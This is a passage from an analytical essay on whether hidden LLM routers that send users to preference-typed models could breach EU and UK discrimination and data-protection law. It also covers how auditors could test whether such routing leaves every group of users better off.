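In 1999 and 2000, the electricity company CHEZ installed the meters in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, on pylons six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts, it put them at 1.70 metres. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, complained that she couldn't check whether her bills were right.

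In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the EU held that this was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice because most residents were Roma. Several facts suggested that it had. The company did this only in Roma districts, had said in other cases that Roma people did most of the tampering, and called the problem "common knowledge" instead of proving it. Once such facts raise a presumption of discrimination, the company has to disprove it.

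This rule could help users of a hidden router, though they would still need some facts first. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives the example of a bank's website that denies a customer a loan. The customer can't see why, or whether the algorithm rejects more women than men. The Court says that a firm's refusal to disclose information must not defeat the directive's purpose, so a provider that kept its routing records secret would take a risk.

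If the practice was not direct discrimination, the Court thought it was probably unjustified indirect discrimination. The table applies the Court's steps to a router that sends people who write in Nigerian Pidgin to a model that gives brief answers.

| Step | The meters | The router |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently neutral rule | Past tampering in the district | Wording of the message |
| Particular disadvantage | Mostly Roma residents couldn't check their meters | Mostly people of Nigerian origin miss useful details |
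| Legitimate aim | Preventing theft and accidents | Giving people answers they like |
| Appropriate | Apparently yes | Only if the wording predicts what they like |
| Necessary | Doubtful, since other companies had gone back to normal heights | Doubtful, since the provider could ask |
| Proportionate | Apparently not, since the practice was also stigmatizing | Perhaps for recipes, but hardly for chest pain |

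The disadvantage doesn't have to be serious at the second step, but its severity matters at the last step. Saving money would be a weaker aim than pleasing users, because neither EU nor British courts accept cost alone as a justification.

Evidence from competitors can be decisive at the fifth step. A post by Nikolova's barrister on EU Law Analysis (2015) reports that another Bulgarian supplier had moved the meters in a large Roma district back to a normal height, and that customers there paid 95 percent of charges. A provider would similarly struggle to justify its routing if a rival served the same users well by asking them how much detail they wanted.

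CHEZ also promised to send a lifting platform within three days if a customer asked in writing to read a meter. The Court still considered it extremely difficult, if not impossible, for residents to monitor their electricity use. A court might therefore not accept a provider's defence that users can always ask for a longer answer.

Nikolova was not Roma, but the Court held that she could rely on the directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. Lawyers call this discrimination by association. By the same reasoning, a White teacher who grew up in Lagos and writes in Pidgin could challenge the router. Since 2024, the Equality Act has expressly allowed such claims for indirect discrimination.

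The dialect writer with the tight chest would probably fail at an earlier stage, because people from north-east England are unlikely to count as a separate ethnic group. The Court of Justice of the EU describes ethnic groups as sharing such things as nationality, religion, language and culture. People who write in a second language could also have trouble. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, and that a rule counts as ethnic discrimination only if it disadvantages a particular ethnic group, not just people born abroad. Second-language writers would do better in Britain, where the legal definition of race includes nationality.

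### When a guess becomes sensitive data

Data protection law applies whether or not a user belongs to a protected group. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in amended form after Brexit, covers information about identifiable people. Its "special categories" of data include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age, sex or a preference for short answers. A company may not process special category data unless an exception applies, and for routing the most realistic exception is the user's explicit consent.

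The Court of Justice counts information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait as sensitive data. In 2022, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the ban on processing such data applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A router that labels someone conservative because they asked about hunting and church is therefore processing sensitive data, even if that person votes for the left.

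Dialect is a harder case. The British regulator's guidance puts more weight on whether an organization means to infer ethnic origin, or treat people differently because of it, than on whether the data hints at it. If every hint counted, almost any long conversation would be sensitive, and a provider would need special permission to answer. Under the regulator's approach, a stored note that Agnieszka is probably Polish is sensitive, but the missing "the" in her message need not be.

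The rules also hinder audits. A provider can't easily check for indirect discrimination without knowing users' ethnic origin, which it normally needs their consent to record. The EU's AI Act partly solves this by letting providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions.

### Is choosing a model a significant decision?

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their preferences, so guessing a user's type is profiling. The provider needs a legal basis for it, must tell users about it, and must give them a copy of their data if they ask. If the legal basis is the provider's legitimate interests rather than consent or a contract, users can object.

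Article 22 sets stricter rules for decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision needs explicit consent, a law that specifically allows it, or a contract that requires it. If the decision rests on consent or a contract, the user can also demand human review. A router decides alone, so whether these rules apply depends on whether its choice has a legal or similarly significant effect.

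Routing a recipe question to a different model doesn't significantly affect the user. European regulators' guidance on significant effects mentions decisions that affect access to credit, jobs or health services. A provider could say that its chatbot only gives information and that a user who writes in dialect remains free to call an ambulance. But people who don't know the warning signs may not call, so the effect of routing a medical question is at least arguably significant.

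The bank's assistant from the American example is a stronger case. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. Similarly, choosing a model that leaves out the cheaper loan could largely determine which loan a customer takes. Unlike in *SCHUFA*, the customer makes the final choice, though without knowing all the options. Human review of every routing decision would be impractical, so a bank might prefer to give everyone the default model for questions about loans.

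Britain relaxed its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, firms can generally make significant automated decisions if they inform people and let them contest the result and get human review. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

The EU may follow. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. A company could rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even if a human could have made the same decision. Early in 2026, a draft by the member states appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments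 agreed on their position on October 21, and it keeps the current definition of personal data. Negotiations on the final text can start only once the European Parliament also has a position, and the existing rules apply until those negotiations succeed.

### What the AI Act adds

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, and materially distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Ordinary misrouting falls well short of this. But a router that identified people in deep poverty and sent them to a model that persuaded them to take ruinous loans could break the ban, even if the provider had only set it to maximize sales, because the ban covers effects as well as aims. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever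 is higher.

The Act also forbids systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by inferred race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. A voice assistant's router could break this rule if it guessed a speaker's race from the sound of their voice. The rule normally would not cover the same guess made from typed text.

The Act also lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. A general chatbot is not on the list, even when people ask it about their health. Systems on the list need risk management, checks for bias in their data, and human oversight. A provider can sometimes avoid these duties by showing that its system performs only a minor task, but not if the system profiles people. A router that helped assess job applicants by type would therefore count as high-risk.

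These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Council gave its final approval on June 29, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments also clarify that the EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider built the underlying model, with exceptions such as financial institutions. Most typed models would fit that description. The EU did not delay the bans on exploiting vulnerabilities and on biometric sorting.

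### Types that match no protected group

A router might save money by giving a less accurate model to users who seldom lower their ratings for mistakes. If these users have the same mix of ages, sexes and ethnic origins as everyone else, none of the discrimination laws above applies, even though they get worse answers for no good reason.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022) report in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* that some Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance if the customer's apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. In an invented case, an electricity company finds that 5 percent of customers with a certain car, postcode and age leave a debt of €1,000, so it demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone in that group. The average loss is only €50 per customer, and 95 percent of the group would have paid their bills.

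They argue that this can be unfair even if no protected group suffers more than others, because it can make poor people poorer, rely on criteria that seem irrelevant, and be wrong about individuals. They admit that the distinction is unclear in practice, since poverty is often correlated with ethnic origin.

The legal scholar Sandra Wachter's 2020 article on "affinity profiling" concerns advertisers that group people by presumed interests, such as an interest in African American culture, without claiming to know anyone's ethnicity. Wachter argues that the existing legal concept of discrimination by association should protect everyone in such a group. They wouldn't have to prove or reveal their own background, and people whom the system had misjudged could sue too. This would help with a user type based on Nigerian music, but not with one based on tolerance for mistakes, because discrimination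 by association still requires a link to a protected group. In later work, Wachter proposes protecting groups that algorithms create, arguing that people can't see or control the criteria that put them there.

Lawmakers could also replace closed lists of protected characteristics with open ones. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination "on any ground such as" sex, race or language, and ends its list with "other status". But it binds states, and affects companies only indirectly, through states' duty to protect people. If a similar rule bound companies, a provider might have to justify any difference in how it treats users, including giving longer answers to people who write longer questions. Providers couldn't easily predict which differences courts would accept. Courts might also respond to many trivial complaints by applying a weaker test, and then use that test for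 race and sex as well.

Zuiderveen Borgesius prefers sector-specific rules. A rule for health information could require every version of a model to include the same urgent warnings. This would protect the dialect writer without anyone having to decide whether people from north-east England are an ethnic group. But a general assistant may get questions about recipes and chest pain in the same conversation, so its router would first have to identify which sector's rules apply.

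## How can one test whether routing leaves every group better off?

Requiring every version of a model to include the same urgent warnings would prevent one kind of harm. To find out whether routing harms a group in other ways, a provider has to compare the answers the group's members get with those they would have got from the default model. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) developed such a test for medical prediction models, which often use traits such as age and sex.

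### The fair-use conditions

They call the use of group traits fair if no group does worse than it would with a generic model, trained without those traits, and no group would do better with the version meant for another group. If $R_g(h)$ is the error rate of model h for group g, $h_0$ is the generic model and $h_g$ is the version for group g, then

$$R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_0) \quad \text{and} \quad R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_{g'}) \quad \text{for all groups } g, g'$$

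If both conditions hold, people do best on average by stating their group truthfully. Otherwise, some have a reason to hide it or lie about it. For example, a dialect writer might switch to standard English to get a longer answer.

In an invented example, a model has to predict who has an illness and knows only age and sex.

| Group | People | Truly ill? | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalized model |
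|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | No | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 101 | | 50 | 24 |

The generic model has no information that distinguishes these people, so it predicts that nobody is ill, which is right for 51 of the 101. The personalized model adds a score for age to a score for sex. Any such scores that flag both young men and older women must also flag young women or older men. The model must therefore be wrong about at least one group, and it makes the fewest errors when that group is the smallest, young women. Personalization cuts the total from 50 errors to 24, but all 24 fall on young women, for whom the generic model made none. Young women would also get more accurate predictions by claiming to be older men, so the model breaks both conditions.

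Real models can also become less accurate for some groups when they use group traits. When Suriyakumar and colleagues added age and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnoea, its overall error rate fell from 20.4 to 19.4 percent, but its error rate rose from 19.3 to 21.9 percent for women over 60 and from 23.9 to 26.7 percent for men under 30. The most common way of adding group traits produced a statistically significant violation in four of the six clinical datasets they studied. Training a separate model for each group, the closest counterpart of typed models, removed every violation in one dataset. In another, it raised the error rate for HIV-positive patients over 30 by 10 percent.

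A simple remedy is to give the generic model to any group that does worse with its own model. The check requires training only one extra model, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of groups. Six groups need six comparisons with the generic model and 30 with each other's models, so an auditor has to allow for some differences that arise by chance.

### Testing a router that guesses

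The medical models know each patient's age and sex, whereas a router has to guess each user's type. Even if every typed model suits its own type, misrouting can leave people worse off. For people who share a true type and a protected characteristic, routing beats the default on average only if

$$\text{share matched} \times \text{gain} > \text{share misrouted} \times \text{loss}$$

Users who keep the default count as neither matched nor misrouted. The threshold rule for routing doesn't guarantee that every class of user will be better off.

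The earlier example with groups A and B shows how easily an audit can miss the users who lose. The router used a typed model only when the estimated probability of a match was at least 67 percent. A match gained the user 1, and a mismatch lost the user 2. The table shows the average change from the default under five ways of grouping the same users.

| How the audit sorts users | Average change |
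|---|---|
| All together | +0.17 |
| By the model they got | Detailed +0.47, plain +0.17, default 0 |
| By group | A +0.24, B +0.10 |
| By true type | Want detail +0.09, want plain answers +0.27 |
| By group and true type | A: detail +0.6, plain −0.6. B: detail −0.8, plain +0.7 |

This router would pass an audit by race or sex alone, or by taste alone. Only an audit that combines race or sex with taste would show that 35 percent of users belong to a class that routing leaves worse off. The remedy from medicine doesn't work here either, because the provider can't give the default to people in A who want plain answers without being able to tell them from people in A who want detail.

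An auditor needs evidence of users' true types that the router didn't use, because relying on the router's own guesses would count every user as correctly routed. One way to get this evidence is to have a random sample of users compare answers from each typed model and the default without knowing which is which. The sample should include people who have stopped using the chatbot, since misrouted users may be the most likely to leave.

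Both fair-use conditions are relative, so a router can meet them while serving a group badly. In the dialect audit by Koul, for example, routing made no significant difference to accuracy, but the strongest model still did much worse in Indian English than in standard English. A provider could also meet them by comparing its typed models with a poor default. An audit should therefore report each group's accuracy as well as the change due to routing, and its baseline should be the best single model that the provider could offer at the same cost.

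### What ratings and averages hide

Users' ratings are a poor measure of accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues' Arena estimates imply that when two answers differ only in length, and the longer one is above typical length and one standard deviation longer than the other, a user with average tastes prefers it 60 percent of the time. A faultless answer beats one scored 7 out of 10 slightly less often than that. If the flawed answer were longer by the same amount, it would win about 52 percent of the time. A provider that judged its router by votes could therefore record this loss of accuracy as a small gain.

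People also can't rate what an answer leaves out, because a user who sees a short list of suitable-looking options can't tell that a better one is missing. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how many useful options models included in their answers. With a user profile in the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 86.5 to 46.9 percent, and the models left out different options for different groups.

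Using a language model as the judge can make personalization look better than it is. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people rated 54.6 percent of personalized answers no better than generic ones, and every language model that judged the same answers scored them higher than people did.

Averages across models can mislead as well. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared answers that used a person's stored memories with answers that did not. Under ordinary instructions, people more often preferred the answers that used memories when GPT or Claude wrote them, but the answers without memories when Gemini did. Typed models could differ in the same way, so each needs its own comparison with the default.

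Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, show how to test with past data whether a personalized policy would beat the best single option overall. There is little reason to use a router that fails such a test. But passing doesn't show that every group is better off, because the router could still resemble the illness model, in which total errors fall but one group bears all of them.

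An audit should report users' preferences separately from its checks of accuracy, completeness and refusals, because a tone the user likes does not make up for a wrong drug dose.

### How many people an audit needs

Each additional trait divides users into smaller groups, and results for small groups are unreliable. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, worked out how far this limits any audit. They define the benefit of personalization as the smallest gain that any group gets:

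$$\gamma = \min_g\,\big[R_g(h_0) - R_g(h_g)\big]$$

The auditor has to decide whether at least one group loses or every group gains at least some chosen amount, such as one percentage point of accuracy. With 19 yes-or-no traits, there are 524,288 groups, so even an audit of eight billion people, roughly everyone on Earth, would have only about 15,000 people in each. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, with that many people and groups, any test would do no better than a coin toss for some populations. With 50,000 people, the limit is three traits.

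As a rule of thumb, they suggest having more people in each group than there are groups. This is too lenient for small gains. If 50,000 people are split into 16 groups of 3,125, they easily satisfy the rule, but by their calculations that is enough people for at most 15 groups if the gain is one point.

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, tightened the result and derived a minimum group size. For predictions that are either right or wrong, with d equally large groups, a required gain of ε and a permitted error probability of v, each group needs at least

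$$m = \frac{\ln\!\big(1 + 4d(1-2v)^2\big)}{\ln(1+\varepsilon^2)}$$

people. The error probability is the average of the chance of seeing a benefit that isn't there and the chance of missing one that is, so a coin toss scores 50 percent. The table uses a lax limit of 25 percent.

| Groups | People per group, 1-point gain | People per group, 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11,000 | 440 |
| 8 | 22,000 | 880 |
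| 64 | 42,000 | 1,700 |

No test can be reliable for every population with fewer people than these numbers, and a particular test may still fail with more. A provider that wants to check four user types across six ethnic groups and two sexes has 48 combinations. To detect a five-point gain in each, it would need at least 75,000 people whose true tastes it knew.

These figures describe the worst case, and a good design can reduce them. If the auditor gives both models the same questions and only one answer in ten changes between right and wrong, the differences vary much less. About a tenth as many people would be enough, by the formula Cornelis and colleagues give for bell-shaped differences. An auditor can also test accuracy without recruiting anyone, by sending each typed model thousands of test questions. But measuring how often the router misjudges people, and how much they mind, requires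 real users.

Sometimes the data can't reliably show whether personalization helps every group. Cornelis and colleagues tested whether adding age and race improved predictions of which hospital patients would stay more than three days. Among 13,337 patients, overall accuracy rose by 0.26 points, but for the 696 younger non-White patients it fell by 2.16 points. They wanted to detect gains as small as 0.2 points, but any test for gains that small would have had an error probability above 40 percent.

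The outcome then depends on where the burden of proof lies. In their test, Suriyakumar and colleagues presume that the personalized model harms nobody until the data show otherwise. The other two studies start from the presumption that at least one group fails to benefit. With too little data, the same model therefore passes the first test and fails the others. Cornelis and colleagues expect the hospital would keep the generic model. Suriyakumar and colleagues likewise advise against asking people for sensitive information unless it demonstrably improves their predictions.

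### What other designs need to know about the user

Silent routing is only one way to give people different answers. The alternatives differ in how much information they require. A court would consider much the same alternatives when asking whether a less harmful practice was available.

| Design | What the provider needs to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | What they say they want | Questions take time, and people may not foresee what they need |
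| Offer a visible choice of models | Nothing until they choose | Users have to understand the difference |
| Steer one model | Their wishes, stated or learned | Works poorly if the provider knows only their group |
| Vary style and hold facts constant | A guess about style | Something has to check that the facts survive |
| Use the default when unsure | How reliable each guess is | People with unclear signals get fewer benefits |
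| Personalize only for people who opt in | Whatever they choose to share | Everyone else depends on a good default |

Letting users see and choose their model largely satisfies the condition that nobody should prefer another group's model, because anyone who does can switch. This works for length and tone, which users can judge for themselves, but it doesn't protect someone who picks the brief model without knowing that it omits warnings.

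A personalized system can ask users too much or too little. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) lists errors of both kinds, including asking about something the user has already answered and answering confidently despite an unresolved hint. It also lists acting on a preference that the user has since dropped, which a single question at sign-up would not prevent.

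*Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) describes opt-in systems in which people decide which traits to report each time they use a model. For example, a patient could state her sex but not her HIV status. Anyone who reports nothing is guaranteed the performance of a generic model, so they are no worse off than they would be without personalization.

Steering needs no second model, and in the Arena simulations it did slightly better than choosing among ten models' answers. PAFO's single reward model also avoids routing users, though specialist models would serve people with uncommon tastes better. Neither design guarantees that everyone gets the same facts.

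### Holding the facts constant

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, built a system that lets a user's identity affect the style of an answer but not its content. They first asked Llama 3.3 70B the same factual questions under 18 user identities, such as a teenager, a Hindu or an unemployed person. The model's accuracy varied by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities. Yet probes of its activations distinguished true answers from false ones with 86 to 87 percent accuracy for every identity. The model seemed to encode the same information for each identity but express it differently.

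Their system works in three stages.

1. It finds statements of identity in the message and removes those that don't affect what a correct answer should contain.
2. It answers the remaining question.
3. If the provider wants personalization, it adapts the style of that answer to the user, then checks that the meaning is unchanged. If the meaning has changed, the user gets the neutral answer.

For example, one user mentions being in high school and then asks which sign marks the covenant for Jewish males. The system drops the remark about school but keeps "Jewish", because the answer depends on that word.

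Zhang and colleagues tested the first two stages with three open models on factual accuracy, general knowledge, ambiguous questions and refusal of dangerous requests. They measured how far results for each identity differed from the average. The system reduced these differences by 77 percent on average compared with ordinary prompting, and by 45 percent compared with an instruction to ignore the user's identity. Used alone, that instruction increased the differences in refusals by about a third. The system didn't reduce accuracy. Llama answered 80.5 percent of the factual questions correctly with it, and 80.3 percent when users gave no identity.

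In a test of the third stage, the system wrote versions of its answers for high school students and for people with PhDs. The versions differed substantially in reading level but only slightly in quality. For the question about chest tightness, such a system could write a short answer for someone who likes brevity, and its check should reject any version that omits the symptoms that warrant an ambulance.

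Most of the original differences averaged less than one point, so the 77 percent reduction is small in absolute terms. Deciding which details matter is also difficult. The system's rewrites agreed with human judgement in 98.8 percent of 500 cases, but it once removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. Wrongly removing age or pregnancy from a medical question could make the advice dangerous.

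The larger gap is that the system looks only for stated identities, so it would find nothing to remove from a message written in dialect. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) addresses differences in phrasing by rewriting prompts in neutral language and taking a majority vote over several answers. This modestly reduced the largest difference between groups, from 0.28 to 0.22 on the paper's scale. However, answers can become more alike without becoming more correct, and rewriting can lose part of the question.

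### Can competition protect people with unusual tastes?

Competition might make some auditing unnecessary if users could easily leave a provider that served them badly. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) analyse when it would in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. In their model, several AI providers each want to influence what users do, as a drug company might want doctors to prescribe its products. The providers first commit to how their AI models will behave. Each user then picks the provider that serves them best, talks to its AI model and makes a decision.

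They compare a market in which providers can treat each user differently with one in which every provider must offer everyone the same model. Their main condition concerns what providers want from each user. Let $F_{ji}$ measure how much provider j likes what user i does. The condition requires that

$$\text{provider } j\text{'s utility} = \sum_i \lambda_{ji} F_{ji} + c_j, \qquad \text{user } i\text{'s utility} = \sum_j w_{ji} F_{ji} + c_i$$

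with no negative weights and constants $c_j$ and $c_i$. Each provider's interests must therefore separate into a part for each user, and each user's interests must be a mixture of what various providers want from that user. No provider has to share any user's goals, and the condition has to hold only approximately, for some of the providers.

Under this condition, personalization guarantees that each user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information the actual providers share. This holds in any equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no provider gains by changing its behaviour alone. If one user did worse, some provider could profit by offering that user something better without changing what it offers anyone else, so it doesn't matter how common the user's tastes are.

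Without personalization, the same condition can leave every user badly served. Suppose provider 1 gains 1 point if Ann learns the truth and 3 points if Ben stays uninformed, while provider 2 has the same payoffs with Ann and Ben swapped. If each provider must tell both users the same thing, both stay silent, because a provider that spoke would gain at most 1 point and lose 3. If they can tell each user something different, provider 1 informs Ann and provider 2 informs Ben. Both users then learn the truth, and each provider gets 1 point instead of 3.

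Personalization also protects existing users when someone with different interests joins. Without personalization, a single newcomer can make a provider withhold information from everybody. To give users a similar guarantee in that case, Collina and colleagues need the stronger condition that some providers' interests are mixtures of users' interests, and further assumptions about what those providers can communicate. In one of their proofs, a provider uses the first message to ask who the user is. Users have no reason to lie, because telling the truth gets them the best treatment.

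Preference-typed models fall between the two markets. A provider can treat types differently, but everyone assigned to a type gets the same model. Someone with unusual tastes who shares a type with many others therefore lacks the full protection of personalization, and a misrouted user gets a model designed for someone else.

Collina and colleagues checked the conditions against opinion surveys, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Mixtures of several models matched a group's opinions better than any single model, and adding models improved the match further. But some groups, including very conservative Americans, remained harder to match. The stronger condition also fitted 30 to 40 percent worse than the weaker one. The models weren't competing for users, and the researchers measured average errors, whereas the theorems depend on the largest errors.

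The theory also assumes that users learn how well each provider serves them and then choose the best one. Hidden routing makes this harder, because a friend's good experience with a chatbot may come from a model the user will never be routed to. Competition is weakest where users can't judge the answer. A patient who never hears about a drug's side effect has no reason to switch to a provider that would have mentioned it.
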